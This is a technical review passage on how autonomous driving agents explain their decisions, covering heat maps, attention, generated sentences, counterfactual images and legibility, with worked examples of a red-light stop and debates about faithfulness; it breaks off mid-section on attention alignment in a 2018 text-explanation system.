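# Explanations that autonomous driving agents produce: heat maps, sentences and causal statements

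## What counts as an explicit explanation, and what is an inferred one?

An autonomous driving agent is the software that turns a vehicle's sensor readings into movement. Some agents also explain what they are doing, using a heat map over the camera image, a sentence on a screen, a list of the scene features relevant to the decision, or a causal statement. People want these explanations because modern agents rely on neural networks, which hold millions of learned numbers that nobody can read to find out why the car braked. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) list the people who may need to know: passengers, pedestrians and other road users, the engineers who build and repair the vehicle, and the regulators, insurers and accident investigators who have to judge it.

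An explanation here means any information, whether text, speech or image, that people can understand as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. An explicit explanation is one that the driving agent delivers together with its decision. An inferred explanation is worked out by someone outside the agent, without the agent supplying anything for the purpose. For example, a pedestrian sees a car slow down and concludes that it will stop, or an engineer feeds altered images to the software and finds out which change makes it drive on.

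### From sensors to a stop

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides autonomous driving into perception, localisation, planning and control. When a car approaches a red light at a junction, for example, perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings that includes the red light. Localisation determines the car's own position, say forty metres before the stop line. The planner then chooses a trajectory, which is a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds. In this case the positions get closer together and end at the line. Control converts the trajectory into brake pressure.

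In a modular agent, perception and planning are separate components, and the message from perception to the planner contains an entry for the traffic light. An engineer who wants to know why the car stopped can look up that entry. The drawback, according to *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024), is that an error in an early component carries over into later ones and accumulates. End-to-end driving removes the message between components. One jointly trained network maps sensor data to a trajectory or to controls, and training adjusts all its internal stages to produce good driving.

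But such a network may not contain an entry for the light. Suppose it learned by copying human drivers, and its training videos often showed red lights together with queues of stationary cars. It may then brake for the light, the queue, or some unnamed combination of the two. The car stops in the right place in each case, so an observer can't tell from the stop alone which one caused it.

### Four explicit explanations of one stop

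A saliency map is a heat map that marks the image regions that some method scores as important to the agent's decision. It shows where those regions are, but not why they matter. If a bright patch covers the traffic light and the parked cars stay dark, the network could be responding to the colour red, or to the signal's pole because poles stand at junctions. The map fits both explanations equally well. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, warns that people still have to interpret such maps.

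A sentence can specify that the reason for stopping was a traffic light's colour rather than its pole. Atakishiyev and colleagues' 2021 overview gives the example "Stopping because the red signal is on", which describes the action and gives a reason for it. The description alone would explain little. Omeiza and colleagues class "what are you doing?" as a non-causal question, and "why did you do X?", "why did you not do Y?" and "what would you do if Z?" as causal ones.

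A concept list has a fixed vocabulary, and the agent marks each entry as active or inactive. For example, "red light" may be active while "pedestrian crossing" and "obstacle ahead" are inactive. Xu and colleagues used 21 explanation templates for four driving actions in their BDD-OIA dataset of driving scenes. A short vocabulary makes it easy to compare thousands of stops, but the agent cannot report a cause that is not on the list.

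The last kind, the causal statement, makes the strongest claim. An example is "The red light caused the stop, and with a green light the car would have driven on." The second half is a counterfactual, meaning it describes the same situation with one thing changed. Anyone with access to the agent can test it by changing the light.

### The same stop from outside

An onlooker has only the car's motion to interpret. Roboticists call motion legible when an observer can infer the robot's intent from it quickly and confidently, a definition that *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) takes from earlier work. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) distinguishes legibility, which concerns what a person can understand by watching a robot, from explainability, which concerns producing reasons for what the robot did.

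Legibility has a usual measure, which *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out. Let P(t) be the probability that the observer assigns to the robot's true goal after watching the first t seconds of a motion that lasts T seconds, and let f(t) be a weight that favours early moments. Then, with both integrals running from 0 to T,

Legibility = ∫ P(t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

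Suppose a car takes four seconds to approach a line, with f(t) = 4 − t, and an onlooker at first thinks the car is equally likely to stop at it or drive through. If the car brakes late and the onlooker becomes certain only after two seconds, the score is 0.63. If it begins to slow at once and the onlooker is certain after one second, the score is 0.78. Predictable motion, by contrast, takes the most efficient path to a goal that the observer already knows. Predictability can conflict with a high score, since an early, slightly inefficient movement often reveals the goal.

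A high score means that people can tell early what the car is going to do, but it doesn't show whether they know why. A car can follow the same trajectory whether it stops for a red light or for a child on the crossing. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) adds that an observer may find behaviour predictable while holding a false belief about its goal, as long as the behaviour happens to serve that goal too. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* points out that much of the evidence on legibility comes from people who watched passively and with full attention. Pedestrians have other things to attend to. Some designers therefore give vehicles lights or surface displays that signal yielding or the intention to move off, and *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) reviews this work. Such a signal is an object, but it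 conveys only an intention, without the reason for it.

An analyst can infer more than an onlooker by running the agent again. The simplest test is to change the red light to green in the recorded image and leave everything else the same. If the new trajectory crosses the stop line, the light mattered, but if the car still stops, something else in the scene was enough to stop it. Zablocki and co-workers' GIFT method does this at scale for a network that classifies which manoeuvres are possible. It generates altered images that flip the network's output, and a language model then proposes candidate factors from descriptions of the alterations. For "cannot turn right", the candidates included red traffic lights, dense traffic and a wet road. Further edits add or remove each factor, and the analyst measures how much the output changes.

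The alternative is to fit a simpler model to the agent. The analyst collects many of the agent's decisions and trains, for instance, a decision tree on a few readable variables, such as the colour of the light and the distance to the car in front. The branch that leads to "stop" is the explanation. The tree's fidelity is how often it reproduces the agent's decisions. High fidelity is weaker evidence than it seems that the tree has identified what the agent responds to. If red lights and queues nearly always occur together, a tree that tests only for queues will usually match an agent that responds only to lights. The method is also hard to extend to a whole driving network. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel reviewed end-to-end driving and found no study that had translated an entire network into a more interpretable model. Researchers still study these networks from outside, and two papers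 from July 2026, *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) and *What Do They See?* (2026), apply interpretability methods to end-to-end networks and to models that combine vision, language and action.

### The object, its maker and the path to the action

Discussions of these methods often conflate three questions: whether an explanation exists, who computes it, and whether it helps produce the action. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) define an explainable system as one whose output comes with an additional output in the form of an explanation. This definition answers only the first question, and they note that the additional output may not accurately reflect the causal chain behind the decision.

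An object such as a heat map or sentence lies on the path to the action if the agent uses it to compute the trajectory, so that changing the object can change the driving. Two heat maps can look identical and differ in this respect. Aksoy and Yazici, whose work Kuznietsov and colleagues review, built a braking controller that predicts a saliency map and uses it to choose an action. Most saliency tools compute a map that the agent does not use, so deleting it would not change the driving. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki and colleagues, 2021) notes more generally that a network can produce auxiliary outputs alongside its decision without using them to reach it. The table places each account of the red-light stop in its usual design.

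| Account of the stop | Is there an explanatory object? | Who or what computes it? | Does it lie on the path to the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map from built-in attention | Yes | The driving network | Yes: the weights scale the features that the network goes on to use |
| Heat map from gradients | Yes | A separate tool, in the laboratory or in the car | No |
| Sentence | Yes | A text generator attached to the driving network | Usually not |
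| Concept list | Yes | The driving network | Only if the planner takes the list as input |
| Causal statement | Yes | A component that compares the scene with altered versions of it | Usually not |
| Legible motion | No, only the motion itself | The onlooker, who infers the intent | The motion is the action; the onlooker's reading of it plays no part |
| Probe with altered images | None from the agent | The analyst | No |
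| Simpler fitted model | None from the agent; the analyst builds one | The analyst | No |

In the top row, attention means learned weights that make a network rely more on some parts of its input than on others. An object on the path can influence the driving, but its position there does not show how much influence it has, since a planner can receive a concept list and give it almost no weight.

### A heat map from an engineer's tool

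A gradient heat map is hard to classify as an explicit or an inferred explanation. A gradient measures how much the network's output, such as the planned braking, would change if one input value changed slightly. A tool computes the gradients by working backwards from the output through the network's layers, then colours each region of the input by the result. The tool uses values from inside the driving network, but the network does not produce the map itself. The map could therefore count as an explanation the agent delivers or as an instrument an engineer uses to infer one.

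Surveys put different kinds of heat map in different categories. Zablocki and colleagues call gradient maps post-hoc, meaning that the method explains a finished model, although they note that one such tool, VisualBackProp, is fast enough to run in the car. They class built-in attention and generated sentences as explanations "by design". Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel make nearly the same division, with saliency maps under post-hoc and attention and natural language under "intrinsic". The categories can overlap, since Zablocki and colleagues list one attention-based system, by Kim and Canny, in both.

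Kuznietsov and colleagues sort methods chiefly by how they are used to make driving safer. Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient tool, appears under four of their five headings, with uses that include locating sun glare and monitoring for accidents. Omeiza and colleagues classify gradient maps mainly under "input influence", based on the kind of information the maps contain, and do not classify explanations by when they are produced. They defend including these maps by arguing that heat maps are useful even if they sometimes fail.

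Sentences are also hard to classify. Kuznietsov and colleagues restrict "ante-hoc" explanation, the opposite of post-hoc, to systems that work at least partly with explicit symbols, but their own table lists driving networks that produce sentences as both ante-hoc and without symbols.

Much of this disagreement comes from using one label for several distinctions. "Post-hoc" describes when and how someone computes an explanation, not whether the agent delivers it. Delivery is the better test of whether an explanation is explicit or inferred. If the vehicle runs the gradient tool on every frame and shows the map with its decision, the map is an explicit explanation. If an engineer runs the same tool on a recording a week later, the map is evidence for an inferred explanation, even though the computation and any flaws in it are the same.

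### Convincing and correct

A rationalisation is a justification produced without access to the process that made the decision, as when a commentator watches the dashboard video and explains why the car stopped. An introspective explanation draws on the internal state of the driving network. Kim and colleagues drew this contrast for driving agents in 2018. Access to the internal state does not guarantee that an explanation gives the right reason, and a commentator without access may still guess correctly.

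Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the decision, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that the two should be kept strictly separate. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Training rewards it for sounding like those people, so it favors plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. They call such a generator post-hoc, while the driving surveys call it "by design". Omeiza and colleagues warn that most driving datasets contain video of the road but nothing about the vehicle's internal state, so explanation methods developed on them may not be very faithful to the vehicle.

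A generated explanation can describe the scene correctly but give the wrong reason for the car's action. For example, the network might brake at a junction because of the queue ahead, while the generator writes that the light is red. If the light is in fact red, a passenger who checks the sentence against the view through the windscreen may take it for the car's reason. The passenger would then expect the car to stop at a red light with no queue, but it would drive on.

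An explicit explanation is easier to use than an inferred one because it arrives with the decision, in words or pictures, and requires no experiments or access to the software. But an explanation can be easy to read and still be wrong, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it is correct. Zablocki rates language explanations from driving models as highly interpretable but not faithful, and counterfactual explanations obtained from outside the model as only moderately interpretable but faithful. These are one-word ratings of whole families of methods, from a researcher who works on counterfactuals himself. Still, there is a good argument for them, since a counterfactual test records how the agent behaved when something changed, whereas a generated sentence may not depend on anything that influenced the driving.

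Zablocki also reports a small user study with 20 people in each group. Participants without explanations correctly predicted a driving classifier's decision on new images 52% of the time, compared with 70% for those who saw counterfactual images. Participants were not told that the classifier had a flaw, which was that obstacles on both sides of the road affected whether it classified a right turn as possible. Of those who saw counterfactuals, 65% found the flaw, while no one in the group without explanations did. Inferred accounts can therefore inform people too, once an analyst has produced them. No group received sentences, so the study does not show that sentences would have done worse.

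Even if an explanation helps users perform better, that does not prove it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn which outputs to trust, although every highlight misrepresents the model. They also argue that a claim that a model is interpretable by design needs the same tests as any outside explanation method.

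Inferred explanations also have faults. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that popular tools for scoring the influence of inputs give inconsistent results, and that it is hard to tell how faithfully a simpler model represents the original. Plausible explanations are not always less faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that plausibility and faithfulness rose together in explanations from language models, though the sample was small and another language model judged plausibility.

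Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be faithful for every input, because an explanation simplifies the process and so loses information. They prefer to ask for which models, tasks and inputs it is faithful enough to use. A driving agent's "because the light is red" might be faithful enough at an empty junction, where the light is the only thing to stop for, but not in a queue, where the car ahead is another reason to stop.

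## How does a driving network show which parts of the image mattered?

A heat map assigns a score to each region of the camera image. The score can measure how sharply the output responds to a small change in the region, how strongly the region activates the network's internal features, how much the output changes when the region is removed, or how much weight the network gave the region in its decision. These measures can highlight different regions of the same image, so readers can interpret a heat map only if they know which measure it shows.

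### Gradients and Grad-CAM

Let S(x) be the output to be explained, such as a braking score, for an image x. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define the gradient map as

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

which gives one number for each pixel value. A single backward pass through the network produces all the numbers, so the method is cheap.

Gradients mislead when the network's response has levelled off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the braking score depends on the redness r of the traffic light. It rises as S = 2r until r = 0.5 and then stays at 1. At a fully red light (r = 1) the slope is zero, so the gradient map leaves the light dark, although the light is the whole reason for braking. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the slopes along a path from a baseline image x̄, often a black one, to the real image:

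E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In the example, the slope is 2 along the first half of the path and 0 along the rest, so the light scores 1, the full braking score. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, x − x̄ is zero for every black pixel, so the black parts of a car ahead score zero however much the network relies on them.

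Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of values that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of feature map k at grid cell (i, j) in the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM averages the gradient ∂S/∂A_k over all cells to get one weight w_k for each feature map, and then computes

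E(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j))

If one feature map responds to red lamps and a stronger response increases braking, that map gets a large weight and the cells around the lamp light up in the heat map. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) point out in *VisualBackProp* that Grad-CAM cannot show fine detail. This is a drawback on the road, where a distant traffic light may share a grid cell with its pole and the sky behind it.

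### VisualBackProp and PilotNet

Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted a map that a test car could compute while driving. Their driving network, PilotNet, takes an image from a front camera and outputs a steering command, 1/r, where r is the turning radius. It has a fixed normalisation layer, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. It learned from road images paired with a human driver's steering.

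VisualBackProp uses activations, the values that the network's units take for a given image, instead of gradients. It is based on the intuition that deeper layers contain less irrelevant information but have a lower resolution. The method averages the feature maps in each layer into a single map. It then enlarges the deepest average to the size of the one before it and multiplies the two cell by cell, so that a region stays bright only if both layers responded there. It repeats these two steps until it reaches the input image, then rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The whole process takes less computation than one forward pass through the network.

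For a pixel X with value γ(X), Bojarski and colleagues prove that the score has the form

φ(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ_P Π_e a_e

The sum covers every path P from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, the product covers the steps e along that path, a_e is the activation at each step, and c is a constant. The VisualBackProp paper's measure of a pixel's actual contribution has an additional factor, w_e/(a_e + b_e), at every step, where w_e is the learned weight of the connection and b_e is a bias. VisualBackProp drops this factor to save computation. A path with strong activations therefore counts in full even when one of its connections has a weight near zero. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) objects that the method ignores the fully connected layers, so it may not show what contributed to the output. In PilotNet, NVIDIA designed those layers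 to act as the steering controller.

The maps looked sensible. In one image they highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. In another, where the road had no painted lanes, they highlighted the parked cars that marked its edge, and in a third they highlighted the grass at the roadside. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a type that, as far as the team knew, was not in the training data.

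*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether these regions controlled the steering. The researchers selected all pixels above a brightness threshold in the map and widened the selection by 30 pixels. They shifted those pixels sideways and left the background in place, then did the reverse. Across 200 images, moving the highlighted regions changed the median steering output almost as much as moving the whole image, while moving the background had a much smaller effect.

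This test is good evidence that the highlighted regions together determine how the car steers. It doesn't show which object within them mattered, and the 30-pixel margin includes surroundings that the map had left dark. It also doesn't show that the map reflects PilotNet in particular. A simple lane-marking detector might pass the same test, because any competent steering network has to respond to lane edges. And because PilotNet outputs only a steering command, its maps cannot explain why a car brakes at a red light.

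### Covering the traffic light

Masking measures importance by removing something. For a region R,

I(R) = S(x) − S(x with R masked)

Suppose a network gives a braking score between 0 and 1, and it gives 0.92 at an empty junction with a red light. If an engineer covers the light with a grey patch, the score falls to 0.31. The light's importance is the size of that drop, 0.61. Covering the parked cars at the kerb instead lowers the score to 0.90, so their importance is 0.02. The resulting map is bright at the light and dark along the kerb.

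Now suppose a queue is standing at the same light and the score is 0.95. The score falls only to 0.91 with the light covered and to 0.90 with the queue covered, but to 0.12 with both covered. Tested separately, the two regions have importances of 0.04 and 0.05, although together they account for 0.83. Either is enough to make the car brake, so covering one changes little. A map made by masking one region at a time would therefore show both as unimportant.

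Some of the change in score may also be a response to the patch itself, because the network has probably never seen a grey rectangle on top of a pole. Masking is slow, too, since each region requires another run of the network.

### Attention inside the controller

A network with built-in attention computes its attention weights as part of its driving decision, so mapping them takes almost no extra computation. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) built a steering controller with built-in attention and then used masking to check the attention map.

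Their network shrinks each camera frame to 80 by 160 pixels. Five convolutional layers turn it into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, with a vector x_i of 64 numbers for each cell. A small learned layer f scores every cell using its vector and h, the network's memory of earlier frames. The scores become attention weights:

α_i = exp(f(x_i, h)) ÷ Σ_j exp(f(x_j, h))

The network multiplies each cell's vector by its weight and strings the results together:

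y = (α_1 x_1, α_2 x_2, …, α_200 x_200)

It then computes the steering command from y and the memory. Earlier attention models summed the weighted vectors. Kim and Canny found that keeping the vectors separate, which preserves where each one came from, made the steering predictions more accurate.

The 200 weights always add up to 1, so an empty road receives as much total attention as a crowded junction. A bright cell has more weight than the others in the same frame, but it may still have had little effect on the steering. Kim and Canny expected attention to include some regions that don't matter, because the attention layer has to keep anything that might be relevant for later layers to process. They give the example of a network that attends to trees and bushes where road signs often stand.

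So they added a filtering step. The software enlarges the attention grid to the size of the image and scatters 500 random points over it, more densely where attention is high. It groups nearby points into clusters, across neighbouring frames as well as within each frame, and draws an outline around each cluster. It then blacks out the pixels inside one outline at a time, runs the network again, and keeps the cluster only if the steering prediction gets worse. (The paper's introduction describes setting the attention weights to zero instead, which would be a different test, since blacking out pixels also puts a new dark shape into the image.)

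The data came from three collections totalling more than 1.2 million frames: about seven hours from the company Comma.ai, eight from Udacity and one from a Hyundai research centre. Most of it was highway driving by day in clear weather. The filter discarded 62% of the attention clusters in the Comma.ai data and 58% in the Hyundai data. Attention did not make the steering noticeably worse. On the Comma.ai test set, the average steering error ranged from 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and was 2.54 and 2.58 degrees for two networks without it.

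The 62% is a share of clusters, not of attention weight, and a discarded cluster may have held very little attention. Because the filter masks clusters one at a time, it may discard both the left and right lane lines if either is sufficient for staying in the lane. The true share of irrelevant clusters could therefore be lower. The study also provides no direct evidence about stopping at a light, because the network only steered and the researchers left out frames in which the car was moving at less than one metre per second. Later systems also fed this kind of attention to a text generator.

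### The dispute over attention

Researchers disagree about whether attention explains a language model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models on a range of text tasks and found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions. Similarly, if a driving network would brake just as hard with its attention on the sky as on the traffic light, a bright patch over the light in its heat map is weak evidence that the light caused the braking.

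Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that the conclusion depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test must account for the whole model. They propose four tests. One compares learned attention with uniform weights, and another trains a complete model to reach similar predictions with different attention. Such alternative attention weights sometimes exist, but they performed poorly on a simple diagnostic, which suggests that the original weights had captured something useful.

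Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be the only one possible. If other weights would have produced the same output, a given attention map is not unique, but that doesn't show that the weights the network actually used had no effect. In Kim and Canny's controller, those weights scale everything that reaches the steering layers. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the debate is unlikely to end soon. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges extreme caution, but notes that attention can reveal when a model is focusing on the wrong part of its input.

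The driving evidence best supports that more modest use. Kim and Canny used attention to find candidate regions, but had to mask them to find out which ones mattered. Even accurate attention maps may not help users much. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention did track importance. They concluded from experiments with people that the maps still weren't a suitable way to increase trust and reliance.

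### Maps that survive a scrambled network

A heat map should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests of this for image classifiers. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise because they have no real connection to the images, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

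Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and its combination with Grad-CAM both failed because their maps stayed the same however badly the researchers damaged the network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores became scrambled almost at once, but its maps still visibly showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

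They also found that an edge detector, which involves no trained network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. This makes judging driving maps by eye unreliable. The strongest edges in a road scene tend to be lane markings, kerbs, the outlines of cars and the housings of traffic lights. Good drivers look at these anyway, so a map that only traced edges would seem to show that the network was using the right parts of the image. The design of VisualBackProp creates a related weakness. It never uses PilotNet's fully connected layers, so an engineer could fill them with random numbers and every map would stay the same while the steering became meaningless.

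*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in reply that the results of the weight-randomisation test depend on the images used. In its experiments, each image contains several objects, but only one determines the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlight that object, and their maps look clearly different from those of a random network. The paper concludes that these tests give no reason to prefer either method, and adds that nobody knows what the "correct" map is. This weakens the original ranking of methods. The warning about judging maps by eye still applies, because these experiments also needed images with a known answer to check whether a map was right.

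### Heat maps for planners that output a trajectory

Many recent driving agents use transformers, which are networks built from many attention layers. Some are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and text and produce text as well as a trajectory or controls. These designs make heat maps harder to compute and to read. Each layer has several sets of attention weights, so there is no single attention map to display. After the first few layers, the vector for one image patch also contains information from other patches. *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, a 2026 paper on indoor robots discussed below, combines all the attention weights from layers 8 to 15 of its language model and adjusts them by gradients.

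*TuringPAI* (XPeng Foundation Model Team, 2026) describes a VLA that the car maker XPeng intends for production vehicles. The model takes four frames from each of seven cameras and outputs 72 positions covering the next six seconds. To save computation, its visual part passes only a small set of summary vectors to the language model, each of which can draw on patches from all four frames. Attention weights in the language model would therefore point to summaries instead of places in the image. The team used Integrated Gradients to trace the planned trajectory back to individual pixels. In a left turn at night, the maps highlighted the traffic signal and the rear wheel or taillights of the SUV in front. A version of the model without the summary vectors produced broadly similar maps.

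XPeng presents this as a qualitative comparison, and nobody masked the signal to see whether the trajectory changed. Adebayo and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients maps can still look like the scene even when the network's weights are scrambled. The pictures are consistent with a planner that responds to the signal, but they aren't strong evidence for one.

*Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) tests its maps on a harder task, predicting when the planner is about to make a mistake. The method treats a car's six camera views as one large image and selects regions by how well they preserve the planner's original trajectory, measured by the distance between the original and new paths. The experiments cover three end-to-end planners, UniAD, GenAD and BridgeAD, on the public nuScenes driving dataset, and the paper presents attribution as a predictive signal for planning risk.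 A map that predicts errors would be useful as a warning, but it would not necessarily be faithful, as with the misleading highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

Two papers on robots that follow spoken or written directions use tests that could also be used for cars. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) alters the regions that a heat map highlights and measures how much less likely the chosen action becomes, using the change in −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that action. For example, if altering the highlighted regions cut the probability of "stop" from 0.8 to 0.2, the change would be about 1.4. If the highlighted regions were irrelevant, the change would be near zero.

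*Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) compares attention maps, gradient maps and the product of the two. It adds up how much of each map falls on the landmark named in the instruction, and calculates

RD = P(map on landmark | acceptable action) − P(map on landmark | unacceptable action)

A value near zero would mean that the maps highlight the landmark about as often when the robot goes wrong as when it goes right. The audit also counts acceptable actions for which the map misses the landmark. This could happen because the map is faulty or because the robot used other cues to navigate.

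Computing time is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) describes a planner with a small extra component trained to imitate a slower, exact attribution calculation. The exact calculation raised the time per planning step from 251 to 465 milliseconds, while the trained component added no measurable delay. However, the component adds another layer of approximation, and it may imitate the calculation badly in scenes unlike those it was trained on.

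### Changing the scene until the decision flips

Even a faithful heat map shows only where in the image something mattered, so it cannot show whether a car stopped because of the light's colour. *Driving the Wrong Way* adds that a driving decision usually has several aspects, and saliency maps highlight only the most prominent one. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) instead uses counterfactual images, which are versions of the scene with the smallest meaningful change that flips the decision.

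Finding one is an optimisation problem. Let M be the model to be explained, here a classifier that decides whether a car can move forward or must stop. STEEX first divides the image into regions such as road, car, building and traffic light, which gives a layout L. It describes the appearance of each type of region c with a code z_c. A generator G can turn a layout and a set of codes back into a realistic image. Starting from the original codes z_c⁰, STEEX searches for new codes that minimise

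Loss(M(G(L, z)), y) + λ Σ_c ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖²

The first term is small when the classifier gives the opposite decision, y, and the second is small when the appearance has barely changed. The weight λ sets the balance between them. For a car stopped behind another at a red light, the resulting image showed a green light and the car ahead with its brake lights off.

The two changes may not both have been necessary, so STEEX also lets the user restrict changes to one type of region. When Jacob and colleagues allowed only the traffic light to change, the classifier still switched to "move forward", although a stationary car was blocking the way. A heat map with bright patches on both the light and the car would not have revealed this flaw. In other scenes, green or red gleams on the fronts of buildings were enough to change the decision.

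STEEX can recolour objects but cannot move them, and for a driving decision the distance to the car ahead may matter more than its colour. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, therefore represent a scene as 40 "blobs", each with its own position and shape φ_k and appearance ψ_k. The second term of the objective becomes

Σ_k ( |φ_k − φ_k⁰| + |ψ_k − ψ_k⁰| )

Adding up absolute differences favours solutions that alter only a few objects. In one scene, moving the parked cars on the left closer flipped the decision on going left. In another, the classifier did not choose "stop" even though the car in front already seemed to be braking. Adding a second vehicle with its brake lights on made it choose "stop", which the researchers had not expected. The user study described earlier, with two groups of 20, used OCTET images, and about a third of the participants who saw them still missed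 the planted flaw.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, object that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, which are tiny, often invisible changes to an image that fool a network. Both are small changes that flip an output. An imperceptible pattern of noise over a red light might make a classifier choose "move forward", but a person would learn nothing about traffic lights from it. Browne and Swift argue that the difference is semantic, because a useful counterfactual changes something that people can name. STEEX and OCTET are designed to ensure this by searching only among images that their generators can produce.

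Because of this restriction, the method can find only causes that the generator can produce. "Smallest" also means smallest in the generator's codes, which may not match what a driver would call a small change. An image that flips the decision shows that one change was enough, but other changes might also have worked. *SAFE*, a related method for driving scenes, uses a saliency map to direct the search towards the most influential parts of the image. If the map is wrong, the search may start in the wrong place, but the classifier's response to the finished image still shows whether the change flips the decision.

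STEEX and most of the OCTET experiments explain classifiers that choose among a few actions, which is much simpler than planning a trajectory. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies edited images to an end-to-end driving model. An object detector lists what is in the front camera image, a vision-language model proposes at most one change from a fixed list of permitted edits, and an image editor makes it. The researchers then trace the edit's effect through the model's internal features to the planner's output. They don't search for the smallest change that flips a decision. They instruct the editor to keep unrelated changes to a minimum, but an image editor can still alter a shadow or a distant car when it changes a traffic light, and the planner may respond to that instead.

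## How does a driving agent learn to describe and justify its actions in words?

Researchers train driving agents to produce sentences with a method borrowed from image captioning. They collect driving videos that people have explained in writing, then train a text generator to reproduce those explanations. The generator must also be connected to the driving network, because otherwise it can only describe the road. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) presented what they believed was the first system to justify a driving controller's decisions with both attention maps and sentences. Many later systems train on their dataset.

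### The 2018 controller and its text generator

The controller resembles Kim and Canny's attention-based steering network, but it predicts acceleration as well as changes of course, so its output can include braking. It takes the four latest camera frames, sampled ten times a second and shrunk to 90 by 160 pixels, along with measurements such as the car's speed. The convolutional layers and the attention weights α^c_{t,i} work as in the earlier network, with a vector x_{t,i} for each cell i of a 12-by-20 grid at time t. But this controller adds the weighted vectors together instead of keeping them separate:

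y_t = Σ_i α^c_{t,i} x_{t,i}

A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one moment to the next, turns y_t into a predicted acceleration â_t and change of course ĉ_t. Training minimises

L_c = Σ_t [ (a_t − â_t)² + (c_t − ĉ_t)² + λ_c H(α^c_t) ]

where a_t and c_t are what the human driver did. H is the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a few cells hold most of the weight. A larger λ_c therefore produces sparser maps that are easier to read, but the driving predictions get worse. Raising λ_c from 0 to 100 increased the average acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared, and raising it to 1,000 increased the error to 5.02. A car braking comfortably for a light slows by roughly 3 metres per second squared, so even the best version predicted braking only approximately.

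The text generator is another recurrent network. For each moment of a video clip it receives a vector v_t that summarises the image, together with the controller's outputs â_t and ĉ_t. Before it writes word k, it decides how much to draw on each moment:

z_k = Σ_t β_{k,t} v_t

The weights β_{k,t} add up to 1 over the clip. The generator uses z_k and the preceding words to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary. It outputs a description, such as "the car stops", and an explanation, such as "because the light is red", separated by a marker.

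Kim and colleagues trained the controller first, then froze it while they trained the generator. Information passes only from the controller to the generator, so deleting the generated sentence would not change the driving.

### Aligning the two attention maps

The researchers wanted the sentence to draw on the same parts of the image as the driving decision, and they tried two ways to do this. In one, called strong alignment, the generator has no image attention of its own and receives the controller's vector y_t. If the controller gives parked cars no weight, they contribute nothing to the sentence.

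Under weak alignment, the generator computes its own weights α^j_{t,i}, and training adds a penalty when they differ from the controller's:

L_a = λ_a Σ_t Σ_i α^c_{t,i} (log α^c_{t,i} − log α^j_{t,i})

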